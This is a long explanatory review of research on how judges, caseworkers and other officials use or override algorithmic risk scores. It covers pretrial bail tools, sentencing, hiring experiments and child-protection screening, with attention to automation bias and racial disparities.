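Suppose that, working alone, Anna picks the German applicant in 60% of pairs and Bruno does so in 40%. An AI that always recommends the German applicant then raises each rate by five percentage points, so Anna agrees with the AI 65% of the time and Bruno 45%. The AI has influenced them equally, and Anna agrees with it more often only because she already picked the German applicant more often. Under selective adherence, Anna's rate would rise by more than Bruno's, widening the gap between them. Gaudeul and colleagues found no such widening. This is evidence against selective adherence in their task, although the professionals reported their own preferences and those reports may be inaccurate.

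In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It called for clearer guidance on when to override AI, regular monitoring of outcomes, and feedback to decision-makers on their performance and possible biases. The conclusion that oversight alone is not enough is well supported, since women and Italians did worse under the generic AI even though a human made every choice. But reviewers who mostly ignore a discriminatory AI also weaken its effect. If the generic AI had decided alone, its strong preference for men would have applied in full. The reviewers weakened the influence of both systems, which reduced the harm from the generic AI and the benefit from the fair one.

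### When the other evidence is equal

An American experiment on hiring seems to contradict these results. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with AI suggestions that were neutral or had moderate or severe racial bias. Participants' choices tended to mirror the bias in the suggestions.

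The other evidence may explain the difference. Four of the five candidates in the American study were equally well qualified, so participants could follow a biased suggestion without passing over someone better. In the Dutch teacher studies, following the prediction meant going against evidence on the page. If so, a score will have most influence on borderline cases, where the rest of the file gives a reviewer little reason to disagree. Many of the visa applications that officers found hard to decide would have been borderline in this way. However, the studies also differed in participants, country and task, so this explanation needs a direct test.

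### Workload, repetition and consequences

Participants in a survey experiment normally read a short description and can take as long as they want to decide. Visa officers had only minutes per case, and the relevant document might be somewhere in a long file. Survey experiments with short texts are therefore likely to underestimate omission errors in particular.

Repetition matters because people learn how much to trust a tool by using it. A reviewer may stop checking scores after seeing hundreds of correct ones, or start ignoring them after a few glaring mistakes. The police officers completed at most three scenarios. The professionals in the hiring and lending study made 12 choices, and some later complained in interviews that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

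The effect of real consequences is harder to predict. An official who knows that a wrong decision could separate a family may read more carefully, but may also worry about blame, and following the score is easier to defend if things go wrong. A typical survey also lacks an approval rule like Croydon's, which makes one answer more trouble to give than the other.

A field experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university suggests that decisions in working conditions are not always more sensitive to a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), officers read each application alongside an algorithmic score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, with a sample of 19,545. If officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants who received the more favourable of their two possible scores would have been admitted more often. On average,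 their admission rate was not meaningfully higher, even when the models disagreed substantially.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because the officers were making real decisions as part of their normal work. But it concerns experts choosing students, not junior staff with a quota of visa applications. The study also compared two scores, with no group of applicants whose officers saw no score. A mistake that both models made would not show up, and an officer who ignored every score would look the same as one who used them wisely.

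Reviewers may also respond to only some scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of American caseworkers discussing real families. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. An experiment that uses only mid-range scores could therefore find no influence in an office where very high scores change the discussion, and an average over all cases could hide that influence.

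The design of the admissions experiment would suit public bodies that already have two similarly accurate versions of a risk model, such as an old one and its replacement. A public body could randomly assign each case to one version and compare the decisions where the two scores differ. It could then tell whether the scores influence its staff without knowing which score was right, but it would still need to re-read the files to tell whether staff were following wrong scores.

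## Judges and pretrial risk scores in the United States

American judges who decide whether to release people after an arrest also work with risk scores, and one county let researchers show or hide the score at random. At a hearing, the judge decides what happens to the person until the case ends. The judge can release them on a promise to return to court, attach conditions such as drug testing, or set money bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. Anyone who cannot pay stays in jail without having been convicted. Some courts can also order detention. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that judges make these decisions in minutes and that by law they should set the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety.

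A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Many courts also attach a recommendation to the score, which depends on how much risk local officials are willing to accept. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, has a single scoring formula. However, courts, prosecutors and public defenders in each place choose the recommendation for each combination of scores (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). Two people with identical scores could therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring counties. A judge who overrides a recommendation may agree with the prediction but be willing to accept more or less risk than local officials.

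### Kentucky's mandatory tool

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new state policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still override the recommendation.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson studied what happened next, when there was almost no evidence on how such tools affected real decisions. The Intercept (2020) reported from her study that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

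A similar effect faded much faster in Travis County, Texas, which introduced its risk assessment tool overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that non-financial bonds rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

These results suggest that officials don't inevitably defer more to a tool as they get used to it, but they don't show that the judges had learned when the tool was wrong. Like the British visa officers, judges hear more about lenient decisions that went wrong than about harsh ones. Over several years, this could push even careful judges back towards money bail.

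### The effect of the recommendation alone

Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels before June 2011, so Albright could estimate what the recommendation added. Lenient recommendations began that month for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not for high-risk defendants. If decisions about both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change for the first group is the effect of the policy. Using cases from 2011 to 2013, Albright found that decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, and found a rise of about 40%.

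Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy made them look. Albright estimated how often this happened by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. Judges appeared to have used the levels in about 80% of cases even before the policy. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concluded that the recommendation by itself had raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

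Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score gave the judge no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The 50% increase is compatible with Stevenson's 13 percentage points because it is relative to the starting level. For example, a rise from 26% to 39% is an increase of 13 percentage points, or 50%. Albright's data also end more than two years before the date by which, according to Stevenson, most of the gain had disappeared.

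These effects are large, but automation bias may not be the cause. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed what a mistake would mean for the judge. If someone released without bail commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. A judge could therefore follow the recommendation to reduce their own blame, even without trusting the tool.

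*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study in four large criminal courts, reports that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites a high score might have set bail anyway, so the written reasons are poor evidence of the score's influence, as they were in the Croydon visa files.

### Overrides for Black and white defendants

In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises the results as harsher bond conditions for Black defendants and wider racial disparities in pretrial detention.

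The finding on race warrants more caution than the overall effect. Albright's preview of the results gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and the abstract of the 2025 paper does not mention race. The pattern resembles selective adherence, which the Dutch teacher experiments tested with invented cases. Kentucky's judges made real decisions, but researchers could not randomly vary a defendant's race the way the Dutch experiments varied the teacher's background.

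The judges also knew things the score left out, such as the details of the alleged offence. If these details differed on average between Black and white defendants with the same score, judges could have overridden the recommendation more often for Black defendants without being influenced by race. The bias could also be larger than it looks. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor offences, a Black defendant's record may exaggerate the risk, and treating defendants with the same score equally would already be too harsh on Black defendants.

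### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge, a court officer called a commissioner, chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court that requires no payment.

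The PSA scored each person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and had a flag for violent crime. It used age and eight or so facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area.

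Because the last digit had nothing to do with the person arrested, the two groups of cases were alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Any difference in decisions beyond what chance would produce must therefore come from the printout. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the prosecution and defence saw the printout too, so it could also have changed what they argued. Some or all of the difference could come from those arguments rather than from the judge's psychology.

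The comparison works only for groups. As *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, when a judge agrees with the recommendation in a particular case, nobody knows what the judge would have decided without it. The comparison may also underestimate the effect, because a judge who sees the scores in half the cases may learn which facts produce a high score and start giving those facts more weight in the other half.

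### How the score changed decisions

The interim data cover 1,891 cases. Overall, about three quarters of people got a signature bond with or without the printout, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) separates the cases by what the PSA recommended. The percentages in the first two rows were calculated from the counts in those rows.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
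|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout moved some decisions towards a harsher recommendation and others towards a more lenient one, and these changes cancelled out in the total. The share of decisions that matched the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the printout never led the judge to decide against its recommendation, it changed roughly one decision in 18.

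The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, probably because both relied heavily on criminal history. Most of the 75.5% agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, but someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the judge usually deferred to the tool.

In their final results, Griffin and colleagues again found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the difference was in people who got bail of $500 or less instead. The score may have mattered most for these people, so the effect may have been smaller at other scores.

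PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in the county that shows how a recommendation might tip a decision. A man had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond. One hearing proves little, but it fits the earlier suggestion that scores matter most when the other evidence is balanced.

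### Whether the decisions improved

A judge setting bail can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because nobody sees how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem.

Let $s$ be the share of all people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because of the random assignment, $s$ is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Let $g$ be the share who actually got a signature bond and committed no new crime, which researchers can observe. The share who got unnecessary cash bail is then $s-g$, and the effect of showing the score on that share is

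$$(s-g_{\text{shown}})-(s-g_{\text{hidden}})=g_{\text{hidden}}-g_{\text{shown}}$$

The unknown $s$ cancels out. In the interim data from Imai and colleagues, $g$ was 494 of 943 cases (52.4%) with the score hidden and 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it shown, so unnecessary cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points lower with the printout. The other mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and more elaborate methods, and also found no significant improvement in accuracy.

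They did find that following every PSA recommendation would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white arrestees. Overrides in Dane County therefore seem to have protected the group that overrides in Kentucky seem to have harmed.

Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Their best guesses at the reasons are that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in the county, and that bail itself changed the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If they are right about bail, a judge who blindly followed every recommendation might also have had little effect on crime, so the lack of harm doesn't show that the judge used the score well.

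In the early results, the score's effect also appeared to differ by gender. When judges were shown the score, 84% of women got a signature bond, compared with 79% when they were not. For men, the figures were 72% and 74%. The data included only 400 women, and Imai and colleagues call this evidence no more than suggestive.

Dane County began showing judges the PSA in all assessed cases in January 2020, according to MDRC (2023), a research organisation. That was four years before the final results came out. Because there were no longer any cases with hidden scores for comparison, later changes in how much judges relied on the PSA would be much harder to detect.

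### Sentencing in Virginia

When sentencing, judges weigh risk alongside the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others. Virginia introduced a risk tool for felony sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a policy brief with case studies of Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

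Their later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), shows why. Judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not produce the public safety gains its designers had expected.

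Judges can override a risk score without misjudging the risk, for example out of leniency towards the young. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still believe that youth reduces blame. Counting this override as misuse of the tool would treat a disagreement about punishment as an error in prediction.

Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that age, employment, marital status and race predicted such departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias against an out-group as a possible cause. As in Kentucky, unrecorded differences between cases could explain some of the gap.

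Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That may be too optimistic if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

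### Whether judges override the right cases

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), evaluated bail judges' overrides. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people, while the tool would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If fewer of the judge's 80 than the tool's 80 would later miss court or commit a crime, the overrides improved on the tool.

The judge will have detained some of the tool's 80, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so stricter and more lenient judges see similar people. The researchers therefore used the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

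By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had overridden it at random, like the hypothetical South office. The remaining 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. These profiles are tentative because the study included only 62 judges.

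This result may differ from the one in Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the tool release the same number of people as the judge, which tests how well each ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Some of the PSA's extra errors may therefore come from a strict threshold set by local officials rather than from poor ranking. A judge could be right to reject many of the recommendations in Dane County and still rank people less accurately than the tool.

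Laboratory experiments allow tighter control but are less realistic. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict defendants' behaviour. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effects differed by race for high-risk defendants.

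According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Green and Chen also found that seeing a risk assessment can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. Someone's predictions could therefore improve while their decisions moved further from what a policy intended, for example if they gave less weight to the harm of jailing someone before trial. This would be a serious problem in a real court, but the participants were not judges. They had no courtroom experience to set against the score, heard no arguments from lawyers, and would not face public criticism if someone they released committed a crime.

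### Low reliance and unequal overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only modest effects overall in their review and conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on the scores. They give particular weight to the null result in Dane County and the declining use of scores in Virginia. They also cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending but rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

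The conclusion is reasonable for the average judge, who overrides nearly a quarter of recommendations and so is not simply rubber-stamping them. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. The table from Ben-Michael and colleagues gives an agreement rate of 75.5% for those cases and 69.9% for cases in which the judge did not see the PSA. The difference shows that the PSA had a modest but real influence.

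Their evidence is also incomplete. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively, and their references omit Stevenson's Kentucky study and Albright's work. The large effects Albright found show that judges can respond strongly to a recommendation, at least for a while, although this would not have proved over-reliance.

Sentencing guidelines provide more direct evidence that judges follow wrong advice. They are older, simpler tools than risk scores. They turn facts about a case into a recommended sentence, which officials sometimes miscalculate. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used those mistakes to compare otherwise similar cases. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentence, so a judge's authority to depart from a recommendation is not enough to remove its errors. The study does not give a rate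 of over-reliance.

A high override rate can also hide unequal treatment. In two hypothetical counties, the tool recommends release without bail for 500 white and 500 Black defendants with the same scores.

| | East County | West County |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants given money bail | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Black defendants given money bail | 200 of 500 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
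| Total override rate | 40% | 40% |

Judges in both counties reject the recommendation 40% of the time, so neither county appears to rely on it too much. But in West County, Black defendants lose the benefit of the lenient recommendation far more often. The total is an average of the two groups' rates,

$$o = w_B\,o_B + w_W\,o_W$$

where $w_B$ and $w_W$ are the groups' shares of the cases and $o_B$ and $o_W$ are their override rates. Any pair of rates with the same weighted average gives the same total. A court that publishes only $o$ would give no hint of the gap.

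The total also mixes harsh and lenient overrides. When the Dane County judge saw the PSA, 70 of the 232 overrides were harsher than the recommendation and 162 were more lenient. The total would have been the same even if most of the lenient overrides had gone to one group and most of the harsh ones to another. Courts would need to report overrides by direction and by group, among people with similar scores, to reveal such a pattern.

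Even this would not show that the recommendation caused the gap in West County. If judges there had previously set money bail for 60% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants, the tool would have lowered both rates and left the gap unchanged. As in the hiring and lending experiment, researchers need to compare the gap with and without the tool. Griffin and colleagues made this comparison in Dane County and found no significant change in racial fairness, which suggests that giving judges a score does not always widen the gap.

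## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County when the scores were wrong

During the first 17 months of a new risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff at the county's child-protection hotline saw some scores that a software fault had made wrong. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. This let them identify the wrong scores, which researchers in Dane County could not do, although they could compare decisions made with and without a score.

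The hotline takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener notes the allegation, searches the county's records on the household and recommends whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), far longer than British visa officers had for an application.

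The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) began operating in August 2016. It uses more than 100 facts from linked public records, such as earlier referrals and jail bookings. The first version, which ran until November 2018, predicted each child's chance of being removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and of being referred again within two years if it did not. The software converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the referral.

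### The approval rule for high scores

A removal score of 18 or more made the referral a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still override this and screen the referral out, but had to justify doing so in writing, whereas nobody had to justify investigating a high-scoring family. The county documented and reviewed the overrides.

As with IPIC, staff therefore left an explanation on file only when they disagreed with the tool. Allegheny had one advantage over the visa offices, because an investigator who could not see the score visited every family that staff screened in, and might discover that the investigation was needless. If staff wrongly screened a family out, the mistake might go unnoticed until someone called the hotline again.

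Supervisors often used their discretion. Under the first version, they screened in 61% of "mandatory" referrals, 47% of other high-scoring ones and 31% of low-scoring ones. The county wrote that the rule had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and was considering a stronger approach. It explained that many high-scoring children were older and had long histories with the county, but that staff did not consider the new allegation to be abuse or neglect.

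A stronger rule would help only if staff were overriding the wrong referrals. The 61% figure can't show whether they were, because it is an agreement rate.

### What happened when the score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in the screening tool to study how staff responded to wrong scores. Some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zero, so it could treat a family with several earlier referrals as having none. The researchers recalculated each score with corrected data and compared it with the score staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or close, but some were much too low or too high.

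The analysis excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation, and referrals without a score. That left 27,575 records of children from 11,802 referrals.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All those displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Those displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
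| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff were more likely to override a mandatory label when it was wrong. If $x$ is the share of mandatory labels that were wrong and $r$ is the percentage of correctly labelled referrals that staff screened in, then

$$66 = 57x + r(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r - 57 = \frac{9}{1-x}$$

Staff therefore investigated families with right labels more often than families with wrong ones, by at least nine percentage points, or by 12 if a quarter of the labels were wrong. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. They still investigated 57% of the families whose score should not have triggered the rule (the over-reliance rate), though the call itself may have justified many of those investigations.

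Staff responded more impressively when scores were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to screen in a referral if its correct score was higher. Referrals that should have been mandatory screen-ins were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score staff saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear pattern for scores that were too high but below the top range. Staff seem to have been better at noticing danger that the score had missed than at clearing a family whose score was too high. This may be because screeners most fear failing to investigate a child who is later hurt.

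The investigators' decisions support the staff's judgement. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so it could not have swayed them directly.

### Why the fault was informative, and its weaknesses

In an ordinary audit, the auditor reviews a decision and judges whether it was reasonable. The auditor usually has no independent way to tell that the score was wrong, and may be influenced by it too. In Allegheny County, the researchers could identify wrong scores without relying on anyone's opinion of the decision, and they could examine both agreements and overrides. The staff were handling real calls and did not know that anyone would later compare their decisions with corrected scores. An office could deliberately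 introduce wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomised trial of this kind unethical when it involves real children.

The accident is weaker evidence than a designed test would be. A corrected score is what the model should have produced, but it can still be wrong about a child. The errors were also not random. Families with long records had more data for the fault to remove, so they may have differed from other families with the same displayed score.

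Some scores also changed in the recalculation because staff had updated information about the adults in the case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation led to better records, and better records raised the recalculated score, investigated families would more often look "underestimated" even if nobody had spotted a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the fault did, which is plausible, but they do not report results that exclude the updates.

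It is also unclear whether staff detected wrong scores or gave all scores little weight. A screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the records would screen in more of the families with serious problems, and those families tend to have higher correct scores. Her decisions would therefore match the correct scores better than the displayed ones, even though she had not detected any errors.

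Staff paid some attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of the referrals that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. This rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made no difference to these same referrals. If the displayed label caused the rise, referrals that lost the label because of the fault should have been screened in less often than those that kept it. Differences between families and later updates to their records might explain the contradiction, but the published results don't resolve it.

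Some staff may also have formed a view before seeing any score. The county found that in late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff, screeners had been sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some of the calls they set aside as not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Staff also make mistakes without a score, and some who seemed to resist a wrong score may have made up their minds before seeing it.

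So the study is good evidence that staff's screening decisions did not simply follow wrong scores, particularly when the scores were too low, but weaker evidence that staff recognised the errors.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with decisions based on the tool's scores alone. Soon after publication, the county sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. In discretionary referrals from 2016 to 2018, staff using the tool screened in 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. If the county had investigated every high-scoring child and nobody else, the rates would have been 67.9% and 50.0%, a gap of 17.9 points.

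Part of the difference could arise because the tool-only rule would have led to more investigations than staff decisions did, covering 58% of all children. A stricter rule that covered only the mandatory referrals would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the one staff produced.

The gap was 7.8 points before the tool arrived, almost the same as afterwards, so staff who mostly carried on as before would have produced a smaller gap than the tool alone. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that staff were actively correcting a biased tool, as the title of the original paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, might suggest. As with the hiring and lending professionals in the European experiment, reviewers can reduce a tool's disparities by not following it very closely.

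A smaller gap also does not show that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that accuracy here means correctly predicting the tool's target outcomes, which screeners are not trying to predict.

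The tool may have narrowed the racial gap in some groups. A research summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024) cites an analysis in which the gap in screen-in rates for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. Two of its three authors had helped build the tool. A narrower gap would not contradict the findings on staff, because a tool can reduce the gap when people use it selectively and still produce a larger one if its scores alone determine the decisions.

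### What the screeners knew, and the pressure to agree

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's screeners in a 2022 study. According to Allegheny County DHS, they found that screeners used details of the allegation to explain what was causing the family's problems, and relied on that explanation when deciding whether to follow the score. The first version of the tool could count earlier referrals but had no data on the current allegation. It had no information about, for example, what a teacher had seen that morning or whether the adult behind the earlier referrals had moved out.

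The screeners understood much less about the tool. They did not know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some ran it repeatedly with slightly different information to find out. Yet in a February 2017 county survey, 89% of screeners said they understood the content of the data sources. The staff may have changed between the two studies, but people can also believe they understand a tool until they have to explain a score.

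Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. These accounts come from the county's own summary, which does not report how many screeners felt this way. But the county has little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own tool, so the pressure was probably real for at least some screeners.

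Supervisors can feel pressure to agree even when override rates are high. A supervisor may override a third of the mandatory labels and still accept a few doubtful ones because justifying an override is a nuisance.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny summary identifies as Larimer County. In a trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly selected the households for which social workers could see a score. Teams of about five people heard the full allegation, checked the score if they wanted to, and discussed the family until they agreed on what to do. The score predicted removal from home and, like the first Allegheny version, did not take the new allegation into account.

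Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which don't rely on the agency's own decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the other group. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, for which the corresponding probability was about 5%. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. New referrals and removals from home did not change significantly.

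These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, so an auditor who measured how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Teams that saw the scores seem to have chosen different families from teams that didn't, though the families had similar scores. The two groups of children were equally vulnerable on average, so if screened-out children in one group later suffered less harm, the teams in that group had probably made better choices. Grimon and Mills found such a difference, but it was only marginally significant. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

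A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes. Teams were slightly more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether the family's circumstances had changed when they had a score. Perhaps they could think more about what was new because the score already summarised the family's history. However, the notes vary in quality, and a general reminder to consider family history might have worked just as well.

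Grimon and Mills also argue that people with the tool outperformed the tool alone, but their comparison for child harm does not establish this. Under assumptions that favoured the tool, its estimated results were somewhat worse than the teams', but for realistic effects of an investigation the difference could have been due to chance.

An earlier draft reported strong evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children. The researchers later found that the evidence had looked strong because of an error in how they used their statistical software. The corrected estimates still suggest smaller gaps, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. The Allegheny summary, which predates the correction, cites the 2022 draft for a 56% reduction in the Black–white gap in hospital admissions for injury. That figure should be treated with much more caution, especially as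 only 170 children in the sample were Black.

The trial measures whether having scores helped, which the Allegheny accident could not show, but it does not measure over-reliance because nobody knew which scores were wrong.

### What helped the Allegheny staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original records was a key reason staff resisted wrong scores. The fault affected the data used to calculate the score but not the records, so a screener could still see an earlier referral that the tool had missed. This explanation fits the results, but every screener had the same access, so there is no comparison group without it.

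The order of the work may also have mattered. In the 2017 survey, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never made an extra search after a high score, partly because they had already searched the records. A caseworker who sees a red rating before opening the file doesn't have that earlier search as a safeguard. However, some screeners said they skipped the extra search because the score already used those data, and that kind of trust would let an error through.

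The staff had also made decisions without a score, and they had reason to be wary of this one. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The county could have tested this by comparing new and experienced screeners on the same kinds of wrong score, but the published study does not separate the two groups.

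The evidence best supports the simplest of these explanations, that staff had good information of their own and gave it more weight than the score. It does not show which condition was essential, because time, the order of the evidence, experience and visible errors were all present at once. Most of these conditions were missing in Croydon.

Some of these conditions changed in late 2018, when the second version of the tool added data on the current allegation because screeners had asked for it. That may make the score more accurate, but the score now uses more of the same information as the screener. Grimon and Mills suspect that keeping some information for the workers alone helped the Colorado teams.

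The county also began screening out low-scoring referrals by default, unless staff overrode the decision. At first, the default applied to scores of 10 or less if every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as seven. For these referrals, screeners now see only the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the score. A score that is too low can therefore trigger a default against investigating, which staff in the 2016–17 study did not face. In its 2024 summary, the county still relies on that study for evidence about wrong scores, although it plans to tell screeners which overrides improve or weaken decisions.

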